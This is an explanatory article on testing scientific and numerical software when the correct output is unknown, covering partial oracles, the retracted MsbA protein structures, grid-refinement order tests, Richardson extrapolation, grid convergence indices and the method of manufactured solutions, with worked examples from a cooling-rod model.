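# Testing scientific and numerical software when the correct output is unknown

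## Programs that compute answers nobody knows

Scientists and engineers write numerical software to solve equations for quantities such as the track of a storm, the stress in an aircraft wing or the temperature inside a reactor wall. Testers usually check a program by running it on an input whose correct output they already know and comparing the results. They often can't do this with scientific software, because much of it is written to compute answers nobody knows. Over several decades, engineers, physicists and software researchers have developed other checks for such programs. They refine the grid of a simulation and watch how the result changes, invent problems with a known solution, track totals that physics keeps constant, compare related runs or independently written programs, and look for answers that are easy to confirm. Each check catches some errors and misses others.

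Testers use the word *oracle* for whatever tells them whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It may be a table of known values, a formula, a trusted older program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 694 publications by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting an oracle. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, since a few lines of code can confirm the order, but nobody can yet know the correct output of a program that predicts the climate of 2080.

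In the classic 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Simulations qualify because they are "written in order to determine the answer in the first place." The definition also covers programs that produce more output than anyone could check, and programs whose tester misunderstands what they should do and so trusts an incorrect oracle.

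Weyuker also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Suppose a program computes how a metal rod cools. The rod starts at 100 °C or below, and its ends are held at 0 °C. If the program reports 140 °C anywhere in the rod, it is wrong, because heat flows from hot to cold and no part of the rod can become hotter than the hottest part was at the start. A check of this kind is called a *partial oracle*. It can miss errors, since a reported temperature of 60 °C would pass even if the true temperature were 50 °C.

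### Five ways to get a rod wrong

The cooling rod example is simple enough to show every place where a simulation can go wrong. What a tester can do about an error depends on where it occurs.

The equations may describe the rod poorly. Physicists usually start from the heat equation, ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², where T is the temperature at position x and time t, and the diffusivity α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. This version ignores heat that escapes through the rod's sides and treats α as constant, although in real metals it varies with temperature. Even an exact solution may therefore differ from the measured temperatures.

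A computer cannot store the temperature at every point of a continuous rod, so the program stores it at points a distance Δx apart and advances in time steps of length Δt. A simple scheme computes the new temperature at point i as Tᵢ + (αΔt/Δx²)(Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁). The *discretisation error* is the difference between the exact solution of the heat equation and the exact solution of this approximation. In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, Roy shows that the scheme in effect solves the heat equation with extra terms, the largest of which are −(Δt/2) ∂²T/∂t² and (αΔx²/12) ∂⁴T/∂x⁴. Halving Δx reduces the spatial term to a quarter, and halving Δt reduces the time term to a half. Roy most strongly recommends checking whether a program's actual error shrinks at the rate such a derivation predicts.

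Suppose the starting temperature along the rod is a single arch of a sine wave. The exact solution for this special case is a textbook result. The arch keeps its shape and decays at the rate απ²/L², where α is the thermal diffusivity and L is the length of the rod. With ten intervals along the rod and very short time steps, the scheme makes the arch decay about 0.8% too slowly.

Many schemes link all the new temperatures to one another, so each time step requires solving a large set of simultaneous equations. For big problems, the program starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until it meets a stopping rule. The *iterative error* is the difference between the last guess and the exact solution of the discretised equations. Developers often stop when successive guesses barely differ, but Roy warns that this can mislead, because a slow or stalled iteration also changes very little. A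 better guide is the *residual*, the amount by which the computed answer fails to satisfy the equations.

Rounding also adds error, because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Roy's example is 3 × (1/3), which often comes out as 0.9999999 in single precision. An error that small hardly matters once, but it can matter in a simulation that takes millions of time steps, or in a problem where small changes in the input produce large changes in the result.

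Finally, the programmer may have coded the scheme incorrectly, for example by typing a plus for a minus, an index that is off by one, or the old temperature in place of the new one. The program will often still run and print plausible numbers. Suppose a program has no discretisation error, but someone has entered a value of α that is 0.8% too small. For the sine-shaped rod, its temperatures would match those of the correct program on ten intervals almost digit for digit. A tester cannot tell the cause of an error from its size, and one who accepts 1% errors because the grid is coarse will accept the typing mistake too.

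Engineers distinguish *verification*, which shows that a program solves its chosen equations correctly, from *validation*, which shows that those equations describe the real system well enough. Validation needs measurements of that system, while verification is a matter of mathematics. Roy divides verification into two parts. *Code verification* checks the program for coding mistakes and flawed algorithms, and developers can generally do it once for each set of program options. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in a particular run, and developers must repeat it for every simulation that differs much from earlier ones. Code verification comes first because an estimate of the discretisation error means little if the program has a mistake that affects the discretisation.

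Comparison with experiment is a weaker test of a program than it seems. If a rod's simulated temperature differs from the measured one, the error may be in the equations, the grid, the iteration or the code. Even if the temperatures match, two errors may have cancelled each other out.

### Why scientists test so little

Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies, all published before 2013, to find out what makes this software hard to test. Thirty per cent of the studies reported oracle problems, which probably understates how common these problems are because the figure counts only studies that raised the matter. Weyuker's central reason for the problem is that the answer is new, but there are others. Some models are so uncertain that no single output is correct. Exploratory projects often begin without clear requirements, so testers have no description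 of correct behaviour to test against. Where an approximate answer exists, the tester must still decide how closely the output should match it, which is hard when the program performs thousands of rounded operations. Rounding, truncation and simplifications in the model can all hide a fault in the code.

Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists tend to treat the code and the model it implements as one thing, so they run the code to validate the model without separately checking the code for faults. Their review mentions scientists who thought they had to change the physics or devise new algorithms, but later discovered that small coding faults had caused the trouble.

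Only 12 of the 62 studies in the review reported any of the standard kinds of software testing, and 8 of those 12 mentioned just one kind. Unit tests, which check small pieces of code, were especially scarce in climate modelling, even though a small piece of a climate model may have a known correct output when the whole model has none. One group broke old climate code into testable pieces and found two faults that tests of the whole system had missed.

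Scientists who lack an oracle compare the results of independently written programs, use special cases with an exact solution, turn to experiments or simplified data, or rely on professional judgement. Kanewala and Bieman list a limitation for each. They also found no empirical study of how well these widely used methods detect subtle faults.

### Five retracted papers

The best-known example of the consequences comes from structural biology. Between 2001 and 2005, a group led by Geoffrey Chang at the Scripps Research Institute in California published five papers on the shapes of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Researchers study such proteins partly because related ones help bacteria and cancers resist drugs. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers send X-rays through a crystal of the protein, record the intensities of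 the scattered beams, compute a map of where the electrons lie, and fit a model of the molecule to the map.

Part of the information needed for the map lies in small differences between paired beams. An in-house program swapped the two beams in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference and produced a mirror image of the true map. The researchers then fitted a protein model of normal handedness into the mirrored map. Gawrylewski reported in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that Chang attributed the error to about 10 lines of code.

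*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) shows why the usual checks missed the sign error in the first MsbA structure. Jeffrey made the same mistake on purpose with data from two other proteins, one measured at a fine resolution of 1.8 ångströms and one at a coarse 3.8. He reversed the sign of the differences and ran standard software on the original and the altered data. The statistics that crystallographers find most useful at this stage were almost indistinguishable, because they depend on the size of the differences and the swap changes only the sign. With sharp data, a crystallographer would still notice the error, because the fitted atoms form mirror images of the building blocks that proteins really contain. At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA paper, it is very hard to see which way the protein's spirals turn.

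A later check, the free R factor, did give a warning. To calculate it, crystallographers set aside part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and measure how badly the model predicts the part they set aside. The value for MsbA was high, which the group put down to disorder in the crystal. They then fitted 16 copies of the molecule at once, which lowered it to a value that was not unreasonable for such coarse data. With hindsight, Jeffrey also compared part of MsbA with a related protein of known shape. For one of the two bacterial versions tested, the wrong structure matched the related protein better than the correct structure did. Jeffrey acknowledges that the researchers knew of the resemblance when they built their models, which may have biased the comparison.

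In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein that contradicted Chang's. That December Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew the three *Science* papers in *Retraction*, and the other two papers were later withdrawn. By then other scientists had cited the five papers 729 times. According to Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, laboratories interpreted their data in terms of the wrong structures for five years, some scientists could not publish results that seemed to contradict those structures, and at least one researcher had a grant application rejected for that reason. Petsko quotes Chang's group as admitting that its procedure had given "reasonable refinement values for the wrong structures".

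Some biologists had doubted the structures from the start because they conflicted with the biochemical evidence. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his team "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The biochemical evidence was a good partial oracle in Weyuker's sense, but the doubts did not prevail because nobody had a correct structure to compare with the wrong one, and the published structures had respectable statistics.

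### What a check is worth

Every check in this field is a partial oracle, which can accept a wrong program or output (a *false pass*) or reject a correct one (a *false alarm*). Barr and colleagues express the same idea logically by imagining a "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. A test oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so it has no false passes, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so it has no false alarms. In general, no test oracle is both.

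Testers often trade false alarms against missed faults when they set a tolerance. If the check on the rod rejects any temperature above the starting maximum, even by the last digit, rounding alone may cause a false alarm. A wider margin prevents these alarms but lets more wrong programs pass. Kanewala and Bieman cite an experiment in which a tighter tolerance revealed more coding faults. However, a tolerance tighter than the discretisation error would also reject correct programs.

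Let f be the share of wrong programs that a check accepts and g the share of correct programs that it rejects. After a pass, the odds that the program is wrong equal the odds before the check multiplied by f/(1 − g). Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being wrong and the check never rejects a correct program. If the check accepts half of all wrong programs, a pass lowers the chance to about 11%. If it accepts one in twenty, a pass lowers it to about 1%. The crystallographers' phasing statistics accepted data with the reversed sign about as readily as correct data, so for that error f/(1 − g) was close to 1 and a pass was almost no evidence against it. Running the same statistics on five papers did not help, because repeated passes add evidence only when the checks would miss different errors.

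The figure f depends on which mistakes people actually make, and nobody knows it in advance. Testers estimate it with *seeded faults*, mistakes they put into a program on purpose to see whether a check finds them. Jeffrey's reversal of the sign was in effect a seeded fault. Without such trials, a check can go unexamined for years. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an oracle as "exercised by every test run and tested by none". The same neglect affects newer tools. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which AI language models write oracles or act as them, and found that researchers most often judge such an oracle by its resemblance to a known one, and less often by whether it catches seeded faults.

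Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four classes, all of which are used to check numerical software. Specified oracles rely on an explicit statement of correct behaviour, which for a simulation can be its equations. They include refinement tests, manufactured solutions, conservation checks and residuals. Derived oracles rely on other runs, versions or programs, and include metamorphic relations (known relations between the outputs of related runs) and comparisons of independent codes. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the problem and catch plain failures such as crashes. The human oracle is an expert who looks at the output and finds it believable, which Roy ranks as the least rigorous way to verify a code. Statistical checks are specified if the expected distribution comes from theory and derived if it comes from earlier runs. Mughal and Bilal add a fifth class, in which the verdict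 rests only on what a language model learned in training.

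## How fast the error shrinks as the grid is refined

In a refinement test, a tester runs the same problem on several grids, each finer than the last, and measures how fast the error falls. The numerical method determines the expected rate, which the tester can work out in advance. A different rate is a sign that something is wrong. The test needs some theory to support it, because refining a grid does not always lead to the right answer.

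### Consistency, stability and convergence

As the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero, the equations of a *consistent* scheme approach the original differential equations, and the solution of a *convergent* scheme approaches the exact solution. The cooling rod shows that a scheme can be consistent without being convergent. Its new temperature at point i is Tᵢ + λ(Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁), where λ = αΔt/Δx². The scheme is consistent because the extra terms in its equation vanish as Δt and Δx shrink. But if the temperatures contain a tiny error that alternates in sign from point to point (+ε, −ε, +ε), one time step turns an error of +ε into ε + λ(−ε − 2ε − ε) = (1 − 4λ)ε. If λ is 0.6, every step multiplies the error by −1.4, and after about 110 steps a rounding error in the sixteenth digit is as large as the temperatures. If λ is at most ½, the error never grows.

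A scheme is *stable* if it can amplify any part of its starting data by no more than a fixed factor, however fine the grid. For the rod, a tester who halves Δx must therefore cut Δt to a quarter, since halving Δx alone makes λ four times larger.

Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, proved what is now called Lax's equivalence theorem. It applies to linear problems that start from a given state and are properly posed, which means roughly that a solution exists and that a small change in the starting state changes it only a little. For such a problem and a consistent scheme, stability is necessary and sufficient for convergence. It is sufficient because it limits how much errors can grow. Each time step adds a new error, and consistency makes that error smaller than δΔt for any δ > 0, however small, once Δt is short enough. Stability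 ensures that later steps amplify it by no more than some constant factor K. A run up to time T has T/Δt steps, so the total error is at most KδT, which shrinks to zero as Δt does. Conversely, an unstable scheme must fail to converge for some starting state. It may still converge for specially chosen ones, but rounding errors will probably spoil the calculation.

The theorem does not cover nonlinear equations, such as those for air flow. Lax and Richtmyer remarked that people doing practical calculations often assumed that the usual stability test worked for nonlinear equations too, "so far apparently without misfortune". Later work has relaxed some of the conditions, but according to the lecture notes *Lax Equivalence Theorem*, results for nonlinear problems are still limited. A refinement test on a nonlinear problem therefore tests the scheme as well as the code.

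### Predicting the rate

Consider the equation −u″ = π² sin(πx) for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. It could describe the steady temperature of a rod that a heater warms most strongly in the middle. The exact solution is u = sin(πx), which reaches 1 at the midpoint. A program that solves the equation on a grid of spacing h needs an approximation to u″, which it can build from the values at neighbouring points. Taylor's expansion gives those values as

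u(x ± h) = u ± hu′ + (h²/2)u″ ± (h³/6)u‴ + (h⁴/24)u⁽⁴⁾ ± …

Adding the expansions for +h and −h cancels the odd terms, and rearranging the rest gives

[u(x+h) − 2u(x) + u(x−h)]/h² = u″ + (h²/12)u⁽⁴⁾ + …

The left side is the *central difference* that the program uses in place of u″. The leftover terms on the right are the *truncation error*. The largest of them contains h², so the *formal order of accuracy* is 2, and halving h should cut the error to a quarter.

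The theory also predicts the size of the error here. The leftover term acts like a small extra source, so the error e satisfies −e″ ≈ (h²/12)π⁴ sin(πx). This gives e ≈ (π²/12)h² sin(πx), or about 0.82h² at the midpoint, which is 8.2 × 10⁻³ for h = 0.1. The program's largest errors are 8.27 × 10⁻³ for h = 0.1, 2.06 × 10⁻³ for h = 0.05 and 5.14 × 10⁻⁴ for h = 0.025.

To measure the order from runs, a tester assumes that the error is ghᵖ, where g is an unknown constant. Dividing the error E₂ on a coarse grid by the error E₁ on a finer one removes g. If r is the ratio of the two spacings, the *observed order of accuracy* is

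p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(r)

The three errors give 2.01 for the coarser pair of grids and 2.00 for the finer pair.

### Why the rate is a stricter test than the size

Roy ranks the order test as the most rigorous way to verify a code, followed by checking that the error shrinks at all, and then checking that it is small on one grid. Two faulty versions of the program show why. In one, the programmer typed 3.14 for π in the factor π². In the other, the code averages the source term at the two neighbouring points instead of using its value at the point itself.

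| Spacing h | Correct program: error | Order | 3.14 for π: error | Order | Averaged source: error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.27 × 10⁻³ | | 7.24 × 10⁻³ | | 4.11 × 10⁻² | |
| 0.05 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 2.01 | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 2.80 | 1.03 × 10⁻² | 2.00 |
| 0.025 | 5.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.06 | 2.57 × 10⁻³ | 2.00 |
| 0.0125 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 8.85 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.82 | 6.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 |

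On the first three grids, the version with 3.14 would pass any tolerance that the correct program passes, because the typing mistake partly cancels the discretisation error. But the observed order shows the mistake immediately. The mistake does not shrink with h, so the error stops falling and then grows.

The order test wrongly passes the program with the averaged source. The error from averaging shrinks like h², just as the discretisation error does, so the order stays at 2 even though the error is five times larger than it should be. Passing the order test shows that the program converges to the solution of the right equations at the right rate, at least for the options tested, but not that the error is small.

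A correct program can also fail this test if the solution is not smooth enough, the grid is too coarse, or rounding or iterative errors are large. Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012), in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes*, list these alongside coding mistakes and defective algorithms as reasons why the observed order may differ from the formal order.

Refinement must also be systematic, meaning that the tester refines every part of the grid by the same factor without making the cell shapes worse. This is hard for irregular three-dimensional grids. Veluri and colleagues knew of no commercial software that could do it, so they wrote their own grid generator, which cuts each cube of a regular grid into five tetrahedra.

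### Estimating the error without the answer

Now suppose nobody knows that the exact midpoint value is 1. The program still gives three midpoint values: f₃ = 1.0082654 for h = 0.1, f₂ = 1.0020587 for h = 0.05 and f₁ = 1.0005142 for h = 0.025. Each is the unknown exact value plus ghᵖ, so subtracting one from another removes the exact value, and dividing the differences removes g:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln(r)

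The differences are 0.0062067 and 0.0015445, which gives an observed order of 2.007.

The same assumption leads to an estimate of the exact value, called *Richardson extrapolation*:

f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

With p = 2 this is 1.0005142 − 0.0015445/3 = 0.9999994, which is about 800 times closer to the true value than the finest grid's result. Lewis Fry Richardson published the method in 1910 in a study of the stresses in a masonry dam, which he calculated by hand.

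Roy warns against taking the difference between two grids as the error. A 5% difference implies an error of only 0.71% for a third-order scheme on grids that differ by a factor of 2, but 9.1% for a first-order scheme on grids that differ by a factor of 1.5. Patrick Roache proposed a standard way to report such results in *Perspective* (1994). The *grid convergence index* is

GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / [|f₁| × (rᵖ − 1)]

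where F is a safety factor. It gives a band around the finest result that should contain the exact value. A factor is necessary because the extrapolated value is as likely to lie on one side of the exact value as on the other, so a band with F = 1 would have only a 50% chance of containing it. Roache recommends F = 3 if there are only two grids and the tester has to assume the order. The choice has a neat consequence. When a tester halves the spacing with a second-order scheme, rᵖ − 1 is also 3, and the index is simply the relative difference between the two results. If three grids confirm the formal order, Roache recommends 1.25. In the example this gives a band of 0.064%, and the true error is 0.051%.

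Engineers use the index widely. The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* asks for three grids whose spacings differ by a factor of more than 1.3, and recommends the index with F = 1.25. Its worked example is the flow over a backward-facing step, where the stream separates at the edge and rejoins the wall further downstream. On grids of 4,500, 8,000 and 18,000 cells, the computed distance from the step to the point where the stream rejoins the wall is 5.863, 5.972 and 6.063 step heights. The observed order is 1.53, the extrapolated distance is 6.17, and the index is 2.2%. This error band covers only the discretisation error, not any error in the equations themselves. Roy reviews two studies that found a factor of 1.25 worked well. One of them used at least sixteen grids for each flow, and found that the factor worked well on the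 finer grids.

### When the error formula fails

These estimates all assume that the error is close to ghᵖ. That holds only in the *asymptotic range*, where the grid is fine enough for the largest term of the truncation error to outweigh the rest. *In search of grid converged solutions* (Lockard, 2010) tests how fine that is by approximating the derivative of a single cosine wave. With 4 to 15 grid points, the computed order could vary widely, even where the derivative was fairly accurate. For a bell-shaped curve, one scheme designed to represent waves efficiently would have needed more than 100 points to show its formal order, though it was accurate enough for most purposes with far fewer.

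Real flows are much harder. Lockard simulated air flowing past two cylinders, one behind the other, as a simplified model of aircraft landing gear. The grids had 1.35, 10.1 and 78.3 million points. The code was second-order, but the observed order was only 0.175 for the drag on the front cylinder and 0.115 for the fluctuations in its lift, which gave the lift fluctuations a grid convergence index of 1,070%. The drag on the rear cylinder had an order of 1.85 and an index of 2.66%, but Lockard does not trust this result because the rear cylinder sits in the wake of the front one and cannot have a converged solution if the front one does not. In a similar study of a nose landing gear, one family of grids gave orders close to 2. Lockard calls this "almost undoubtedly fortuitous" because even the finest grid, with 71 million points, failed to resolve some thin layers of the flow.

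The obvious remedy is a finer grid, but halving both the time step and the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the computation by 16. After two such halvings, the finest of three grids takes 256 times as much computation as the coarsest. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough outside the asymptotic range.

On very fine grids, the discretisation error becomes smaller than the rounding error. Liu, Möller and Schuttelaars (2019), in *Balancing truncation and round-off errors in practical FEM*, studied one-dimensional problems with the finite element method, which builds the solution from simple functions on small pieces of the domain. As they added unknowns, the error fell irregularly, then at the predicted rate, and finally rose. In the standard version of the method, rounding error started near 10⁻¹⁶ and grew as the square of the number of unknowns. At that rate, the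 program for sin(πx) would be most accurate with roughly 10,000 intervals, where its error would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

With low-precision arithmetic, rounding error limits convergence much sooner. In *Mixed-Precision in High-Order Methods* (2025), simulations of waves and gas flow converged as expected only with 64-bit numbers, and showed no recognisable convergence with 16-bit numbers. In *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation* (2026), shorter time steps made a shallow-water simulation more accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit, because the extra additions accumulated more rounding error.

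Stopping an iterative solver too early has a similar effect. Suppose the example program solves its equations by Jacobi's method, which recomputes each value from its two neighbours in repeated sweeps over the grid. It starts from zero and stops when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁵ in a sweep. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by cos(πh), which is 0.9969 for h = 0.025. When the changes have fallen to 10⁻⁵, the values are therefore still about 3.2 × 10⁻³ from their converged values, which is six times the discretisation error. The total error is then larger for h = 0.025 than for h = 0.05, so a tester might think a correct scheme is faulty.

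Roy advises keeping both rounding and iterative error at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. If either amounts to 10% of the error on the finest grid, the observed order in the example can be anywhere from 1.86 to 2.15. At 1%, it stays between 1.99 and 2.02. Veluri and colleagues apply the factor of 100 to the finest grid, where the discretisation error is smallest, and they iterated until the residuals had fallen by about 14 orders of magnitude. The Journal of Fluids Engineering asks for a factor of only 10, but its aim is to estimate an error band for one simulation, which needs less precision than finding coding mistakes.

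Finally, Taylor's expansion requires a smooth solution. Across a shock wave in a frictionless gas, the pressure and density jump, so the derivatives in the expansion do not exist. Roy cites work suggesting that, for such flows, schemes of any formal order converge at first order on sufficiently fine grids. An observed order of 1 is then not evidence of a coding mistake, so the test is much less able to detect one.

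### Converging on a wrong answer

A more serious weakness of the three-grid formula is that it cannot detect a mistake that multiplies the solution on every grid by the same factor. The program with 3.14 for π has such a mistake, with a factor of 0.99899. The factor cancels when the tester divides the differences, so the observed order is 2.007, exactly as for the correct program. Further refinement lowers the grid convergence index to 0.016% at h = 0.0125, but the true error there is 0.089%. The order test caught this mistake earlier only because the exact solution was available.

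A program with no coding mistakes can still converge to the wrong answer. In a well-known case, the *Babuška paradox*, a thin round plate rests on its rim and bends under an even load. To divide the plate into triangles, an engineer replaces the circle with a polygon and adds sides as the grid becomes finer. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Avoiding Babuska's Paradox on Simplicial Meshes* (Bartels and Tscherner, 2024) gives the exact solution for a disc of radius 1. In suitable units, and for a material that does not narrow when stretched, the centre sinks by 5/64. The polygon solutions converge to 3/64, which is 40% too little.

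The correct condition at the rim contains a term proportional to the rim's curvature. A polygon has straight sides, so this term is zero on every grid, however closely the polygon follows the circle. Neither nonlinearity nor a shock causes the error, because the equations are linear and the load is smooth. Tian, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *A mixed finite element method for the Babuška paradox* that the limit can be wrong even if each polygon problem is solved exactly. Bartels and Tscherner show that engineers can avoid the wrong limit by fixing the plate's height only at the corners of the polygon, which lie on the true circle.

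A method can converge to the correct solution but at less than its full rate. Tian and colleagues used a method that converges correctly on polygons, and found that the error in the bending forces fell with an order of only 0.49. When they added a correction for the straight edges, the order rose to 1.53. They could measure these errors directly because they had exact solutions to compare with.

Other linear problems can mislead testers in the same way. *Finite element exterior calculus* (2009) describes a standard finite element method for a vector version of the equation −u″ = f. If the region has a corner that points inwards, the method converges to a wrong solution for almost every choice of f. With nonlinear equations, a scheme can keep a shock wave still on every grid when it should move. In all these cases the differences between grids shrink as expected, and testers need some knowledge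 of the true solution to detect the error. Few hard equations have a known solution, so testers often choose a solution first and alter the equations to fit it.

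## Manufactured solutions

Solving a differential equation is usually hard, but finding out which equation a given function satisfies only takes differentiation. In the *method of manufactured solutions*, a tester therefore starts by choosing a function, works out which source term would make it an exact solution, and adds that term to the equations. The program solves the altered equations, and the tester compares its output with the chosen function.

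Take a rod with a steady temperature u and a conductivity k that varies along its length. The equation is −(ku′)′ = f, where f is the heat that a heater supplies at each point. An engineer would normally know f and want u. A tester can instead choose u = sin(πx) and k = 1 + x, and differentiate to get

f = −ku″ − k′u′ = π²(1 + x) sin(πx) − π cos(πx)

Near the left end f is negative, so the heater would have to cool the rod there. This doesn't matter, because the test only checks whether the program solves the equation. The program receives only k, f and the temperatures at the two ends, and has to compute the sine wave from them, so the test isn't circular even though the tester derived the problem from its answer.

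The choice of function hardly depends on the equations. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, starts with a moving wave, U = A + sin(x − Ct), and only then picks an equation for it. One choice is Burgers' equation, uₜ + uuₓ − αuₓₓ = 0, a simple model of fluid flow in which the subscripts stand for derivatives. With U in place of u, the left side is not zero but

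Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct)

If the tester puts Q on the right side, U becomes an exact solution. With a different Q, the same wave also solves a more complicated equation that includes a turbulence term. U can be used with several kinds of boundary condition, since the tester can calculate either its value or its slope at each end.

Roache and Steinberg introduced the procedure in 1984. They had used algebra software to generate about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran for three-dimensional coordinate grids, and Roache thought nobody could check the code by reading it. Oberkampf and Blottner later coined the term "manufactured solution". In 2000 Salari and Knupp of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, applied the method to various engineering codes in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*. Acceptance was slow, but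 according to Roache many specialists now regard the method as the "gold standard".

### Six steps

Roy divides the procedure into six steps. Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) applied them to Premo and Wind, two programs that simulate air flow, in *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*.

1. Choose the equations. The team used the Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction.
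2. Choose the solution. The team built the density, pressure and two velocity components from sine and cosine waves on a square with sides of one metre.
3. Derive the source terms. Algebra software differentiated the waves and wrote the results as Fortran code.
4. Solve the altered equations on several grids. The Euler tests used five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points.
5. Measure the error on each grid. The team calculated the largest error and a root-mean-square average.
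6. Compare the observed order of accuracy with the formal order. Both programs should have been second-order, and their errors did fall about fourfold each time the spacing halved.

The tests exposed coding mistakes. One reduced the scheme to first order by setting a gradient to zero when the user turned off an optional feature called a flux limiter. Another switched on an option for rotation, which added an error that did not shrink as the grid was refined.

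Roy also gives rules for choosing the function. It should be smooth, so that the formal order shows on fairly coarse grids. Roy recommends sines, cosines and exponentials. The program must be able to accept the function's values. For example, a flow program takes the square root of the temperature to find the speed of sound, so the chosen temperature must stay positive. No derivative in the equations should vanish, including mixed derivatives such as ∂²u/∂x∂y. Roache warns against adding separate functions of t, x and y, because the mixed derivatives of such a sum are always zero. No term in the equations should be much larger than the others.

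### A missing term

A small mistake in the rod program shows why the last two rules matter. The program should solve −ku″ − k′u′ = f, but the programmer left out the k′u′ term, so it solves −ku″ = f. The table gives the faulty program's largest error for u = sin(πx), first with constant k and then with k = 1 + x. The middle columns are for a correct program.

| Spacing h | Faulty program, k = 1: error | Order | Correct program, k = 1 + x: error | Order | Faulty program, k = 1 + x: error | Order |
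|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.27 × 10⁻³ | | 8.18 × 10⁻³ | | 5.88 × 10⁻² | |
| 0.05 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 2.01 | 2.04 × 10⁻³ | 2.01 | 6.31 × 10⁻² | −0.10 |
| 0.025 | 5.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 5.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 6.44 × 10⁻² | −0.03 |
| 0.0125 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 6.47 × 10⁻² | −0.01 |

When k is constant, k′ is zero and the missing term makes no difference, so the faulty program converges at second order and passes the test. With k = 1 + x, its error settles near 0.065 as the grid is refined. On a very fine grid the error e satisfies e″ = π cos(πx)/(1 + x), which does not depend on the grid spacing h, so refining the grid cannot remove the error.

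Like the mistyped π, this mistake would go undetected in a refinement test without a known solution, even with k = 1 + x. At x = 0.2 the faulty program gives 0.52898, 0.52528 and 0.52436 on the first three grids. These values converge at an observed order of 2.01, and the grid convergence index gives an estimated error of 0.07% on the finest grid. The true value is 0.58779, so the error is 11%.

A mistake in a very small term can also go undetected. Suppose the tester chooses k = 1 + 0.001x, so that k′ is only 0.001. The missing term then causes an error of at most about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which the discretisation error hides on coarse grids. The faulty program's observed order is 2.01 between the first and second grids and 1.97 between the second and third, which most testers would accept. It falls to about 1.7 on the fourth. Roy and colleagues guarded against this kind of false pass in their Navier–Stokes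 test by setting the viscosity to 10 N·s/m², roughly half a million times that of air. With a realistic viscosity, the friction terms would have been so small that only extremely fine grids could have revealed a mistake in them.

### The trap of simple exact solutions

Before manufactured solutions, testers relied on the few exact solutions that theorists had found, most of them for very simple problems. A standard example is Couette flow, in which fluid moves between two parallel plates, one fixed and one sliding. The fluid's speed increases linearly from zero at the fixed plate to the speed of the sliding plate.

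In the equation for this flow, the viscosity only multiplies the second derivative of the speed, which is zero because the speed profile is a straight line. A program with the viscosity doubled, or with the wrong sign on the whole friction term, would therefore still give the correct profile. The central difference is also exact for a straight line, so the program would have almost no error on any grid. The problem barely tests the friction term, though a tester might take the close agreement as strong evidence that the program is correct.

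Couette flow does not test the terms that describe how the fluid carries its own momentum, because they are zero too. According to Roache, some early claims about the accuracy of commercial flow programs were based on comparisons with Couette flow and similar problems. Realistic test problems can have a milder form of this weakness. In the thin layer of air next to a wing, for instance, the second derivative along the flow is tiny, so a mistake in that term would hardly affect the result.

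### Blind tests with seeded faults

Roache describes an experiment in which Salari and Knupp tested the method itself. Salari had written and verified a program for the full time-dependent Navier–Stokes equations, with many options. Knupp deliberately put mistakes into it, and Salari then tested the altered versions with manufactured solutions. Of the 21 cases, one was a placebo with no mistake, and several had faults outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results afterwards.

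The method found all ten coding mistakes that would affect accuracy, along with several less serious ones. It missed several "formal" mistakes because they did not change the order of convergence, which Roache says the experimenters expected. Roache's chapter gives a typical example of a mistake that the method cannot find, a fault that makes an iterative solver converge more slowly but does not change the final answer.

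Finding all ten mistakes is a good result, but ten is a small sample. A method that missed a quarter of such mistakes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. Salari also knew the program well and knew that Knupp had tampered with it, so a less careful tester might do worse.

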